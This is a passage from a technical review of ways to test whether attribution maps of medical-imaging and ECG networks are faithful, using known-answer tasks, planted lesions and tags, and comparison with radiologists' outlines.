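The correction worked less well for the two thickness measurements than for the pallidum. After correction, 40% and 48% of the voxels that correlated significantly with those measurements still lay outside the target region (last column). These correlations must be weak, because the masked networks couldn't use them.

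### Artificial diseases, lesions and brain age

The ten corrected measurements make up the first of four stages, each more like a real clinical task than the last. For each stage, the researchers trained a 3D ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network adapted to volumetric data.

**Artificial diseases.** A real disease may affect several brain regions at once, so the second stage defines artificial diseases by combining two corrected measurements. A person has the first disease if the area of the gyrus rectus is above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate is at or below the 40th. The second disease combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers dropped everyone between the two percentiles on either measurement, which left about 29,000 people for each disease, a quarter of them patients. The correct map for each disease marks both regions. The networks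 were right 83% and 80% of the time, only modestly better than the roughly 75% they would get by calling everyone healthy.

**Lesion load.** In the third stage, the network predicts the volume of white-matter lesions, small bright spots that become more common with age and are linked to stroke and dementia. The lesions' locations differ between people, so the correct region is each person's own lesion mask, which UK Biobank had produced with an automatic tool. The network predicted the volume very well (R² of 0.93). However, this target was not corrected like the one in the first stage. Lesions are associated with age and large ventricles, so some attribution outside the lesions could be faithful.

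**Brain age.** In the last stage, the network predicts a person's age, which has no known source in the data. The researchers compare its maps with 17 brain regions that earlier research had linked to ageing, which checks the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness. They rank 101 regions by their scores in each person's map and count how many of the top 17 are on the published list. A random ranking would get about three.

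### Results for Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad

Siegel and colleagues used relevance mass accuracy for the first three stages and added two simpler measures for the corrected measurements. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target was among the three highest-scoring brain regions, which a random ranking would achieve at most 3% of the time. The false positive rate is the share of cases in which anything more than 2 cm from the target scored above the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it.

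| Corrected measurement | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP (four rule sets) | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Gyrus rectus | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |
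| Orbital gyrus | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Postcentral gyrus | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Short insular gyrus | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM was inconsistent across brain structures. It found the pallidum in 71% of cases but never found the adjacent putamen. Because its maps are coarse, the researchers also tried earlier layers of the network, which have finer feature maps, but no layer worked for every structure. Moving back one layer group raised the hippocampus score from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered the caudate score from 0.84 to 0.08.

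LRP's maps were sharper, but they often spread over both halves of the brain when only one small structure mattered. A neuroscientist could easily mistake such a pattern for a discovery.

SmoothGrad did well on nearly everything, and its relevance mass accuracy was significantly higher than that of every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. Input times gradient and DeepLift (a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image) also did well. The pattern was the same with DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. The study's main charts rescale each row from the worst method to the best, so they show how the methods rank but not how much of the attribution fell in the right place.

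These results matter because neuroscientists use some of these methods much more than others. Siegel and colleagues counted the methods listed in two reviews of medical imaging. For brain imaging, one review listed 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its close relatives and five of LRP, and the other listed nine and three. SmoothGrad appeared once.

### Why masking the region isn't enough

The networks failed when the target region was masked, which shows that the rest of the brain can't predict the residual by itself. The main text of the study infers from this that any score outside the target is verifiably wrong, but a network given the whole scan may still use the rest of the brain, and there is a good reason why it might.

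Suppose the volume of a structure is $V = G + L$, where $G$ reflects the size of the whole brain, $L$ is specific to the structure, and $G$ and $L$ are independent with equal variance. Regressing $V$ on $G$ leaves the residual $L = V - G$, so a network that predicts $L$ should estimate $V$ from the structure and subtract $G$, which it can estimate from the rest of the brain.

| What the network can see | Best possible R² for the residual |
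|---|---|
| The whole brain | 1.0 |
| Everything except the structure | 0 |
| Only the structure | 0.5 |

In this example, masking the structure reduces R² from 1 to 0, the pattern the researchers found. Yet the best network gives the rest of the brain as much weight as the structure itself, because $G$ is a suppressor variable. The correction stops the network from using other regions as substitutes for the target, as intended, but it also makes subtracting their signal useful for prediction.

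Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that predicting a corrected measurement requires the network to estimate the target region "in relation to the global brain effects removed during correction", and that this is a plausible source of scores outside the target. They reply that suppressors are a rather technical detail of the model's behaviour, and that in biomedicine a map should prioritise regions directly related to the target. This standard is defensible, but it is the statistical association property rather than faithfulness. A faithful map of a network that subtracts global effects would fail it.

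Retraining the networks on images that show only the target region would test how much they subtract. If R² hardly changed, the networks would have little need for the rest of the brain. The researchers report only the opposite check, in which they masked the target region.

SmoothGrad's good scores don't settle this either, because the researchers removed everything below the 99th percentile from the maps before measuring relevance mass accuracy. They chose that cutoff because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. Suppose the target region takes up 1% of the scan and holds half of the total relevance, the other half falls on the remaining 99%, and each half is spread evenly. Each voxel in the region then has 99 times the relevance of a voxel elsewhere. Keeping the top 1% of voxels leaves only the region, and the accuracy rises from 0.50 to 1.00. A network could therefore rely heavily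 on the whole brain and still get a nearly perfect score, as long as the relevance outside the region is spread thinly.

The companion paper on the corrected measurements gives the margin around the mask as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the check does not test tissue just outside the target, but relevance mass accuracy still counts any score more than 2 mm from the target as an error. The false positive rate avoids this problem because it excludes everything within 20 mm.

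### Is the fault in LRP or in the test?

If the networks subtract, LRP's false positives might correctly show what they subtract. LRP tends to highlight the ventricles, which would be a sensible place for a network to detect general shrinkage.

The study's results provide some support for this. LRP's false positives were most frequent for the two thickness measurements, where the correction had left the most correlated voxels outside the target. Across the eight measurements, the share of correlated voxels inside the target has a rank correlation of about −0.75 with the false positive rate of one common LRP rule set. Incomplete correction may therefore explain part of LRP's apparent failure.

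It probably isn't the main explanation, though. For the five measurements with at least 96% of the correlated voxels inside the target, the same rule set still had false positive rates of 0.22 to 0.53, against at most 0.05 for SmoothGrad. The results for input times gradient are also evidence against it. This method marks suppressors in a linear model, as the two-spot example showed, so it should have marked the ventricles if the networks had relied heavily on them, but it did well on the same networks.

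Siegel and colleagues don't think that LRP's basic idea is at fault, since input times gradient is equivalent to its simplest rule. They blame the rule sets that have become standard for photographs, and suggest three mechanisms:

- **A pull towards edges.** Some rules favour sharp boundaries, such as those between brain tissue and the fluid in the ventricles.
- **Ignoring subtraction.** The same rules discard or play down negative contributions, which may help to outline an object in a photograph but can distort the explanation of a predicted number.
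- **Extreme values.** Unusually bright or dark voxels may attract more than their share of the relevance.

A very small network shows how the last two can work together. Let two pixels have the values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. One layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 4$ and $h_2 = x_2 = 3$, and the next computes the output $h_1 - h_2 = 1$. The output always equals $x_1$, so the second pixel has no effect. A rule that counts only positive contributions assigns all the relevance to $h_1$, then divides it between the pixels in the ratio 1 to 3. The second pixel gets 0.75 because it is brighter, and the first gets 0.25. Input times gradient correctly gives 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second. More generally, Sarpong and Commey note that under certain LRP rules a feature without any effect can receive relevance.

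The four rule sets also partly test the third mechanism, because they form two pairs that differ only in the rule for the first layer. In each pair, one set uses a "flat" rule there, which spreads relevance evenly over the inputs whatever their values. The flat rule lowered the average false positive rate over the eight measurements from 0.54 to 0.36 in one pair and from 0.56 to 0.42 in the other. Extreme input values therefore seem to explain some, but not most, of the artefacts.

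In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the bias towards conspicuous structures more directly, using photographs of cats and dogs. They added a faint watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first training set, to half of each in the second, and to none in the third. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark to tell the animals apart. Their AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats.

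Those networks' maps marked the watermark hardly more than the others' did, though they should have marked it much more if the maps reflected what a network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the watermark area's score, while the type of training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. This held for two versions of LRP, integrated gradients and two other methods.

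The result is a bit less damning than it sounds, because a network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one. The networks trained without watermarks lost nearly 0.03 of AUC when half the images had one, so some attribution to the watermark would be faithful. The study also left out the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the methods MRI researchers would most like to know about. Stefan Haufe worked on both this study and the brain study, so the two aren't fully independent.

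LRP's developers do not appear to have published a reply. Siegel and colleagues thank two of them, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, for discussing the implementation, but this doesn't mean that the two agree with the conclusions. Samek had earlier helped to apply LRP to brain age in *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging* (2022), a study of 2,637 people. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, published in February 2025, six months before the criticism, related the relevance maps of brain-age models to measurable features of the ageing brain. For now, it seems reasonable to distrust LRP's standard rule sets on brain scans without rejecting the method as a whole.

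### The reversed ranking on photographs

To test whether brain scans were the problem, Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs, using the outline of the labelled object as the correct region. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad comparatively badly. They conclude that methods developed on photographs don't carry over to brain scans, where the relevant features are often small, diffuse and low in contrast.

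The practical advice, to validate a method on the kind of data you will use it on, is sound. But the comparison changes several things at once:

- **The correct region.** Nobody checked that the network relied only on the labelled object. It could recognise a boat partly by the water. The object is usually also the most conspicuous thing in the photograph, so a method drawn to conspicuous shapes would do well whatever the network had learned.
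- **The task.** The photograph network names an object, while most of the brain networks predict a number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the artificial diseases were also a matter of classification and LRP and Grad-CAM did poorly on those too.
- **SmoothGrad's settings.** The researchers used 20 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.1 for both kinds of image. In the test with computer-drawn scenes by Arras and colleagues, settings in this range were clearly worse than 300 copies with less noise. SmoothGrad might have done better on the photographs with other settings.
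- **The processing.** For photographs, the researchers dropped negative scores and kept the top 5% of pixels. For brain scans, they ignored the sign and kept the top 1%.

The reversal therefore shows that a method's reputation on photographs is a poor guide to its performance on brain scans, but it is weaker evidence about why the two differ.

### Using the test to settle a dispute

The conflicting multiple sclerosis maps mentioned at the start came from the same project. Brain-age models usually overestimate the age of people with a neurodegenerative disease, and researchers want to know which features of the disease cause the overestimate. Siegel and colleagues compared the maps of 142 patients with those of healthy people matched for age, sex, education and other characteristics.

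LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the areas around the ventricles more weight in the patients, which suggests that the model uses their enlarged ventricles as a sign of age. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input times gradient gave those areas less weight in the patients, as if the model had learned to discount changes caused by the disease. The methods disagreed in the same way when the researchers retrained the model from a different random start.

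Looking for agreement between methods doesn't help here, because they split three against three. Their results also aren't independent, since several of the methods are closely related, and anyone who had run only the two most popular ones would have found them in agreement. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* mentions a recent suggestion to look for agreement between several methods, but finds that researchers still mostly support their maps with intuition, hypotheses and earlier findings.

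Saturation does not seem to explain why the maps disagree. The gradient would be small if the predicted age had levelled off for very large ventricles, but DeepLift compares each scan with an average brain instead of making a small change, and its results agreed with SmoothGrad's. The maps should still be compared with caution because the researchers scaled each one to its own high scores. "Less weight" means less relative to the rest of that patient's map, so the ventricles could drop in this ranking merely because another region's score rose.

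The known-answer test supports the second group of methods, since SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input times gradient passed it and LRP and Grad-CAM did not. This is better evidence than a majority vote, but using it requires assuming that methods that correctly locate the caudate on one network also correctly locate disease effects on another.

### Measuring one wave in one lead

The test is simpler with heart traces. A standard ECG records the heart from 12 directions, called leads. Each heartbeat has a small bump at the start (the P-wave), a tall spike (the R-peak) and another bump at the end (the T-wave). In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the height of one of these waves in each lead. An attribution map for the height of the P-wave in lead V1 should mark the P-wave in that lead.

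They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, with two types of convolutional network and three waves, which makes six experiments. For the lead, they calculated a spatial specificity,

$$s_l = \frac{\lVert a_l\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12}\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

where $\lVert a_i\rVert$ is the overall size of the scores in lead $i$ and $l$ is the lead whose wave the network has to measure. A map that treated all leads equally would get 1/12, or about 0.08, and a map confined to the right lead would get 1. For timing, they cut out each heartbeat from 300 milliseconds before the R-peak to 500 after it, averaged the scores over the beats and looked at where they peaked.

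LRP and integrated gradients were the most specific in the six chest leads. In the six limb leads, the plain gradient ("saliency" in the study) was the most specific and varied less from one ECG to the next.

In the timing tasks, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM gave the R-peak the highest score even when the network had to measure the P-wave or the T-wave. According to the study's text, only the plain gradient marked the correct wave most strongly in all six experiments. But according to the caption of the results figure, all the methods gave more relevance to the R-peak and its surroundings than to the wave in question. The gradient's advantage on timing is therefore less certain than the text suggests.

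This test is also weaker than the MRI version because the source isn't fully known. Only two of the six limb leads are independent recordings, and the machine calculates the other four from them. Lead III, for instance, is lead II minus lead I. A network could therefore measure a wave in lead III using only leads I and II, and a faithful map would then get a specificity of 0. The brain researchers tried to remove this problem of substitutes with their correction. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use correlated leads, and they found higher specificity in leads that had less in common with the others.

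Attention to the R-peak isn't necessarily a mistake either. It is the easiest landmark to find in a heartbeat, so a network may use it to locate the P-wave. Attribution methods that multiply by the input will also score it higher because it is tall. If the R-peak is ten times as high as the P-wave and the gradient is the same at both, input times gradient gives the R-peak ten times the score.

### From a known task to a disease

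Wagner and colleagues chose the plain gradient based on this test and used it to study networks that diagnose heart disease. The maps agreed well with textbook descriptions. For previous heart attacks in the front wall of the heart, for instance, they highlighted the early part of the main spike in leads V1 and V2, where cardiologists also look. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't confirm the choice of method, because the networks may also have used features that cardiologists don't.

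*Signal or noise?* gives some independent evidence on diagnosis, using a different collection of ECGs. The researchers disturbed the 30% of each trace that a method had scored highest. The AUC fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and about 0.65 for the plain gradient, but only to 0.92 for Grad-CAM. This matches the wave test, in which the gradient did well and Grad-CAM did badly. Yet SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did poorly on another ECG test, in which they were among the three methods whose maps kept some correlation with the originals after the researchers randomised all the weights.

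The same study describes an earlier one by Storås and colleagues, who also had networks predict the heights and intervals of ECG waves. They found that the maps could differ a lot between methods and between tasks, so a method's success on one measurement is not enough reason to trust it on others. The brain results support this, since a researcher who had tested Grad-CAM only on the caudate would have seen it succeed 84% of the time.

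Failures are more informative than passes. If a method can't find the putamen when the putamen is the correct answer, there is little reason to trust it on a disease whose location nobody knows, at least with the same type of network and scan. A pass shows only that the method can work on such data. That may not carry over to diseases, whose signs may be spread thinly over the whole brain, matter only in combination, and be mixed with traces of the scanner. Siegel and colleagues argue that success across all four stages makes success on a disease more likely. This is reasonable, but the later stages are more realistic partly because their correct answers are less certain.

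The brain and ECG studies also didn't test transformers, although many biomedical foundation models are transformers. Each tested two convolutional networks. Some methods don't run reliably on newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of foundation models for EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), used a version of LRP made for transformers, but it was numerically unstable on two of the models, so the study used input times gradient for those instead.

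*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) tested six models, including transformers. Two of the six were foundation models, DINOv2-L and the medical MedSigLIP. The attribution maps passed a weight-randomisation test but located tumours poorly when compared with experts' outlines. The attribution methods may be inaccurate. However, almost all the images without a tumour in this collection come from a single source, so the models could have learned to recognise that source, and faithful maps would then miss the tumour. A known-answer task on the same models would help to distinguish these explanations.

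Adding such a task takes fairly little extra work for a foundation model with a frozen encoder. A developer who has trained a small classifier for a disease can train another on the same embeddings to predict a corrected brain measurement, then check the second classifier's attribution maps. The two systems differ only in their final weights, so the result should carry over to the disease classifier better than one from a different network. It still wouldn't prove that the disease maps are right, because the disease classifier may use other parts of the embedding. If the embedding doesn't contain the measurement, the second classifier won't learn it and the developer will have to find another task.

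## Signals planted in the images

Researchers can also create a known answer by adding a signal to the scans, either an artificial sign of disease or an artefact such as a hospital's tag. They then train a network on the altered scans. Because they placed the signal, they know exactly which pixels it occupies.

A planted disease sign tests whether an attribution map finds the evidence for a diagnosis. The sign alone determines the label, so high scores elsewhere usually count as errors. A planted shortcut, such as a tag, tests whether the map would show a developer that a network relies on something irrelevant. The map should highlight the tag if the network uses it and not otherwise, so this test needs a network that uses the tag and one that doesn't.

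### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network to distinguish images with two small round lesions from images with none. Each lesion was 10 pixels wide in a 140 by 192 pixel image. The background was either a slice of real brain MRI or Perlin noise, a computer-generated pattern of soft blotches, and the lesions were identical in both. Average accuracy was 94% on the MRI slices and 98% on the noise.

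The researchers then compared eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions. The plain gradient did relatively well on both MRI and noise backgrounds. LRP with its simplest rule did well on MRI but less well on noise, while PatternNet, which estimates the signal from the training data, did better on noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. Performance depended on the kind of image, as it did in the comparison of brain scans with photographs.

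Almost every method looked good on one of the measures, AUC, which here is the chance that a random lesion pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. The two lesions cover only about 157 of the 26,880 pixels. If a map ranks 5% of the background (about 1,340 pixels) above the lesions and the rest below them, its AUC is 0.95, but none of its 157 highest-scoring pixels are in a lesion. Budding and colleagues considered two precision-focused measures more reliable.

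In the maps for images without lesions, the gradient, LRP's simplest rule and one other method marked lesions that did not exist, mostly on the MRI slices. The scores covered only images with lesions, so these errors didn't affect them.

The spots that a gradient map marks in a healthy scan may already look slightly like lesions, so a small change there would affect the output most. Such a map could be faithful, but a radiologist would probably still read it as a sign of disease. A test with planted lesions should therefore include healthy images and report how often their maps seem to show a lesion.

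### Pretraining on photographs and on brain scans

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, made the task harder and used it to study how pretraining affects the maps. Each MRI slice contained three to five white lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the network had to say which. The researchers defined the two types by comparing a lesion's area $A$ with its perimeter $p$:

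$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1. Round lesions had to be above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4, which is about the compactness of a strip six times as long as it is wide.

They started with two versions of VGG-16, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell men's brains from women's on 24,924 MRI slices without lesions. They fine-tuned each on the lesion task to five degrees, from one block of layers to the whole network. If the lesions in an image covered $n$ pixels, they took the $n$ highest-scoring pixels of the map and calculated the share that fell inside the lesions.

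The models pretrained on photographs were more accurate at the task than those pretrained on MRI. But when the researchers fine-tuned only one or two blocks, the photograph models had worse maps with every attribution method. Among models of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI had better maps throughout. A developer who chose a pretrained model by accuracy alone could therefore end up with worse explanations.

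For foundation models, this suggests testing the maps again after each adaptation, and being especially careful with a general image encoder that stays mostly frozen. The evidence is indirect, though. VGG-16 is an old convolutional network pretrained with labels. The MRI pretraining also used scans from the same project as the lesion task, a closer match than most foundation models will have. The researchers also appear to have unfrozen the layers nearest the image first, whereas a developer with a frozen encoder trains only the final layers.

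The quality of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even for images that every model classified correctly. Oliveira and colleagues see this as a high risk of misinterpretation, which seems fair, but the test may cause some of the poor scores. All the lesions in a slice have the same shape, so a network can classify the slice using only one of them. If a slice has four lesions of 50 pixels each, a map that fills one lesion and has its other 150 top pixels in the background scores 0.25, even though that lesion may be the only one the network used.

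The background may also be relevant. Brain tissue shows through the lesions, so nearby pixels could act as suppressors, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. A faithful map would then mark those pixels, and the test would count this as an error.

### Planting a shortcut that the network needs

Recent work on planted shortcuts includes pretrained transformers and foundation models, but mostly tests other tools than ordinary attribution maps. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, studied both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and ECGs. Their models included vision transformers. The method works roughly as follows:

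1. Collect some images with the artefact, such as a plaster next to a mole, and some without it.
2. Find a direction $h$ in the network's internal activations $a(x)$ that represents the artefact.
3. Give every image a bias score, $s = h^\top a(x)$, and have people check the images with the highest scores. Correct the labels and repeat.
4. Use an attribution method such as LRP to show which pixels produced the bias score.

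Pahde and colleagues report that they identified and reduced the biases in all three types of network they tested. But the map in the last step is easy to misread because it shows where the network detects the plaster, even if the plaster does not affect how the network classifies the mole.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) concerns foundation models, but it describes tests of counterfactual explanations rather than attribution maps, and the images are non-medical. In two of the tests, the planted shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the training images. The test images were balanced so that the shortcut did not predict the label. A classifier that used only the shortcut would be right on 98% of images like the training set and 50% of the test images.

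This difference matters because ordinary testing can miss it. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), a study of planted artefacts in chest X-rays, points out that performance figures may not reveal a shortcut if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

Researchers also have to confirm that the network relies on the shortcut. The counterfactual study used photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, in which jets of water are a known shortcut. A classifier trained on the original photographs was already right at least 99.6% of the time, which left almost nothing to repair, so the researchers strengthened the shortcut. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) instead used the pairs of bird species that a network confused most, so that a planted artefact would be a much easier clue than the birds themselves.

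### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed medical test of whether maps expose shortcuts. The main task was to use a hand X-ray to place a child in one of five stages of bone development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers planted one of three signals in the images of a single stage: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

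To measure how much a network relied on a signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the stage $j$ associated with the signal:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it})$$

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for all three signals. They then compared both networks' maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the maps' structural similarity to the ideal map.

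| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand, clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

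The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For SmoothGrad on knees, the figures for the two cases differ by only 0.01. For the gradient on dogs, the clean network's maps were closer to the ideal map of a shortcut than the maps of the network that used one.

Adebayo and colleagues single out guided backpropagation as more prone to false positives because its figures for clean networks are high. But its figures for the other networks are even higher. The gap of 0.07 to 0.20 is the largest of any method on knees and dogs and nearly the largest on hands, so guided backpropagation might be the most useful of the four methods for a developer who has a clean network for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

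### When nobody suspects the shortcut

A developer who already suspects the tag can inspect the maps for tagged images, or remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues were more interested in a developer who suspects nothing and might inspect only untagged images. They compared the two networks' maps for these images. Very similar maps would not reveal the shortcut.

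On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. By the researchers' rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, so the maps from those three methods did differ. The researchers still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. They may be right, because retraining alone can change a map considerably. Comparing two clean networks with different random starts would settle the question. If their maps also had a similarity of about 0.37, the shortcut would have left no detectable trace by this measure.

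*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this work with a measure based on information theory, and suggests why both views could be partly true. Explanations often contained substantial information about whether a network depended on a planted artefact, but people often could not perceive it. A program might therefore detect a dependence that a developer looking at heatmaps would miss.

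Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. The median with SmoothGrad maps was also 3 among participants who had been told about possible shortcuts. The only group that rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had been told about shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which tests whether a user-chosen concept affects the output.

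These participants weren't radiologists and the task wasn't medical, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a hospital would decide. But they show that a visible difference in a map may not be enough to change a decision.

An attribution map also can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't explain this mistake because the patch wasn't in the picture. The researchers instead traced the prediction back to the training images and marked the influential pixels there, which revealed the patch. This method requires access to the training data, which an outside tester of a hospital's model often won't have.

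### Counting false alarms

A complete test needs networks with and without the shortcut, and images with and without the signal. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks on X-rays in which a tag appears on 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Another 20 networks learn from X-rays in which half of each group have the tag. The developer confirms with the spurious score that the first group relies on the tag and the second doesn't. A network's maps raise an alarm if the tag's area gets, on average, at least twice the score per pixel of the whole image. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

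| | Alarms on tagged images | Alarms on the same images without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 20 networks that rely on the tag | 18 | 1 |
| 20 networks that don't | 14 | 1 |

On tagged images, the detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 14/20, or 70%. If 10 of every 100 models in use rely on a tag, the method will raise 9 correct alarms and 63 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a model relies on a tag from one in ten, before the developer looks at any maps, to only one in eight. With a false alarm rate of 10%, half of the alarms would be correct. The second column shows that the method detects almost nothing if the developer happens to inspect untagged images.

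The choice of control networks also matters. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark higher scores than balanced networks, which were trained with it equally often on cats and dogs. Using the networks trained without watermarks as controls would mix the effect of novelty with the tendency to mark anything conspicuous. The balanced networks are a cleaner comparison, but even their maps gave the watermark about twice the average score per pixel, so many of them would have raised a false alarm under the rule above.

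### Are planted signals too easy?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted signal is simpler and sharper than the effects of disease. Disease may thin the cortex by a fraction of a millimetre or change the texture of a whole organ, without leaving an edge that an attribution map could highlight. Siegel and colleagues criticise both lesion studies for altering the images unrealistically. Stefan Haufe and Kerstin Ritter worked on all three studies, so they are partly criticising their own earlier work.

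Clark and colleagues add that a conspicuous lesion can make a method look better than it is. They demonstrated part of the problem by reversing the brightness scale, so that darker pixels had higher values. The images contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But for two methods, Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the score of its area instead of raising it. These methods had been responding largely to high pixel values, so they might do well on a test with white lesions whatever the network had learned.

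Researchers who use simple tests reply that failing one is still informative. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a conference talk, argues that methods that fail on simple artificial tasks will be less effective on real ones. The 2021 study of the same title, on which the talk is based, supports this by showing that attribution methods did worse after the researchers replaced a plain black background with photographs.

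This reply is mostly convincing. If maps look the same for a network that depends on a white tag and one that ignores it, there is little reason to trust them to show a subtle difference in tissue. But artificial images aren't always easier. In the study by Budding and colleagues, gradient maps were clearer on real MRI slices than on artificial noise. A failure also counts against the method only if the network used the whole planted signal, which is uncertain when one of four lesions is enough for the prediction.

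The objection is weaker for shortcuts, because many real ones are as sharply defined as the planted ones. A letter in the corner of an X-ray, for example, is easy to imitate realistically. Other shortcuts are spread across the image, such as the slight changes in colour or brightness that different scanners produce, or the traces a hospital leaves in a tissue slide. The blurred background is the planted signal most like these, and it is the one the maps did not show.

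For disease signs, a pass means more if testers plant dark lesions as well as bright ones and match their contrast to the surrounding tissue, as Clark and colleagues recommend. Testers can also check whether the result holds on unaltered scans. LRP's simplest rule did well on Budding and colleagues' MRI slices, and its near-equivalent, input times gradient, did well on the corrected brain measurements. That agreement is some evidence that the artificial lesions weren't misleading about this method.

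## Comparing maps with expert annotations and published findings

Artificial lesions and planted tags come with a known answer, but real diseases don't. The closest substitute is what specialists already know about the disease. Researchers compare attribution maps with that knowledge in two main ways:

- **Experts' outlines.** Radiologists draw around the disease on individual scans, and the researchers measure how well each patient's map agrees with the drawing. This can catch a map that marks the wrong lung. It only works for findings with a visible border, and the outlines take up a lot of specialists' time.
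- **Published patterns.** The researchers average the maps of many patients and compare the average with the regions that earlier studies linked to the disease. This also works for diseases that nobody can outline on a single scan. But it doesn't test individual maps, so a method that produced the same typical map for every patient could do well.

Both comparisons test whether a map is plausible, but neither shows what the model used. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest. A network could learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse, and would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The drain may lie inside the area that a radiologist would outline, so a map that faithfully highlights the drain could still score well.

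### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The findings included fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and medical devices such as tubes. The study excluded pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis rather than a radiological one. The study is fairly old and covers only convolutional networks, but it also measures how well radiologists agree with each other.

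The comparison worked as follows:

1. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test films. Their outlines were the reference.
2. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark.
3. The researchers trained groups of 30 networks to detect the findings, without showing them any outlines, and computed a heatmap for each finding on each film.
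4. They turned each heatmap into a shape, using an automatic threshold that separates high scores from low ones, and calculated its intersection over union with the reference. They also calculated a hit rate, the share of heatmaps that passed the pointing game.

The radiologists knew which findings each film contained. To keep the comparison fair, the main results include only films on which the networks detected the finding correctly.

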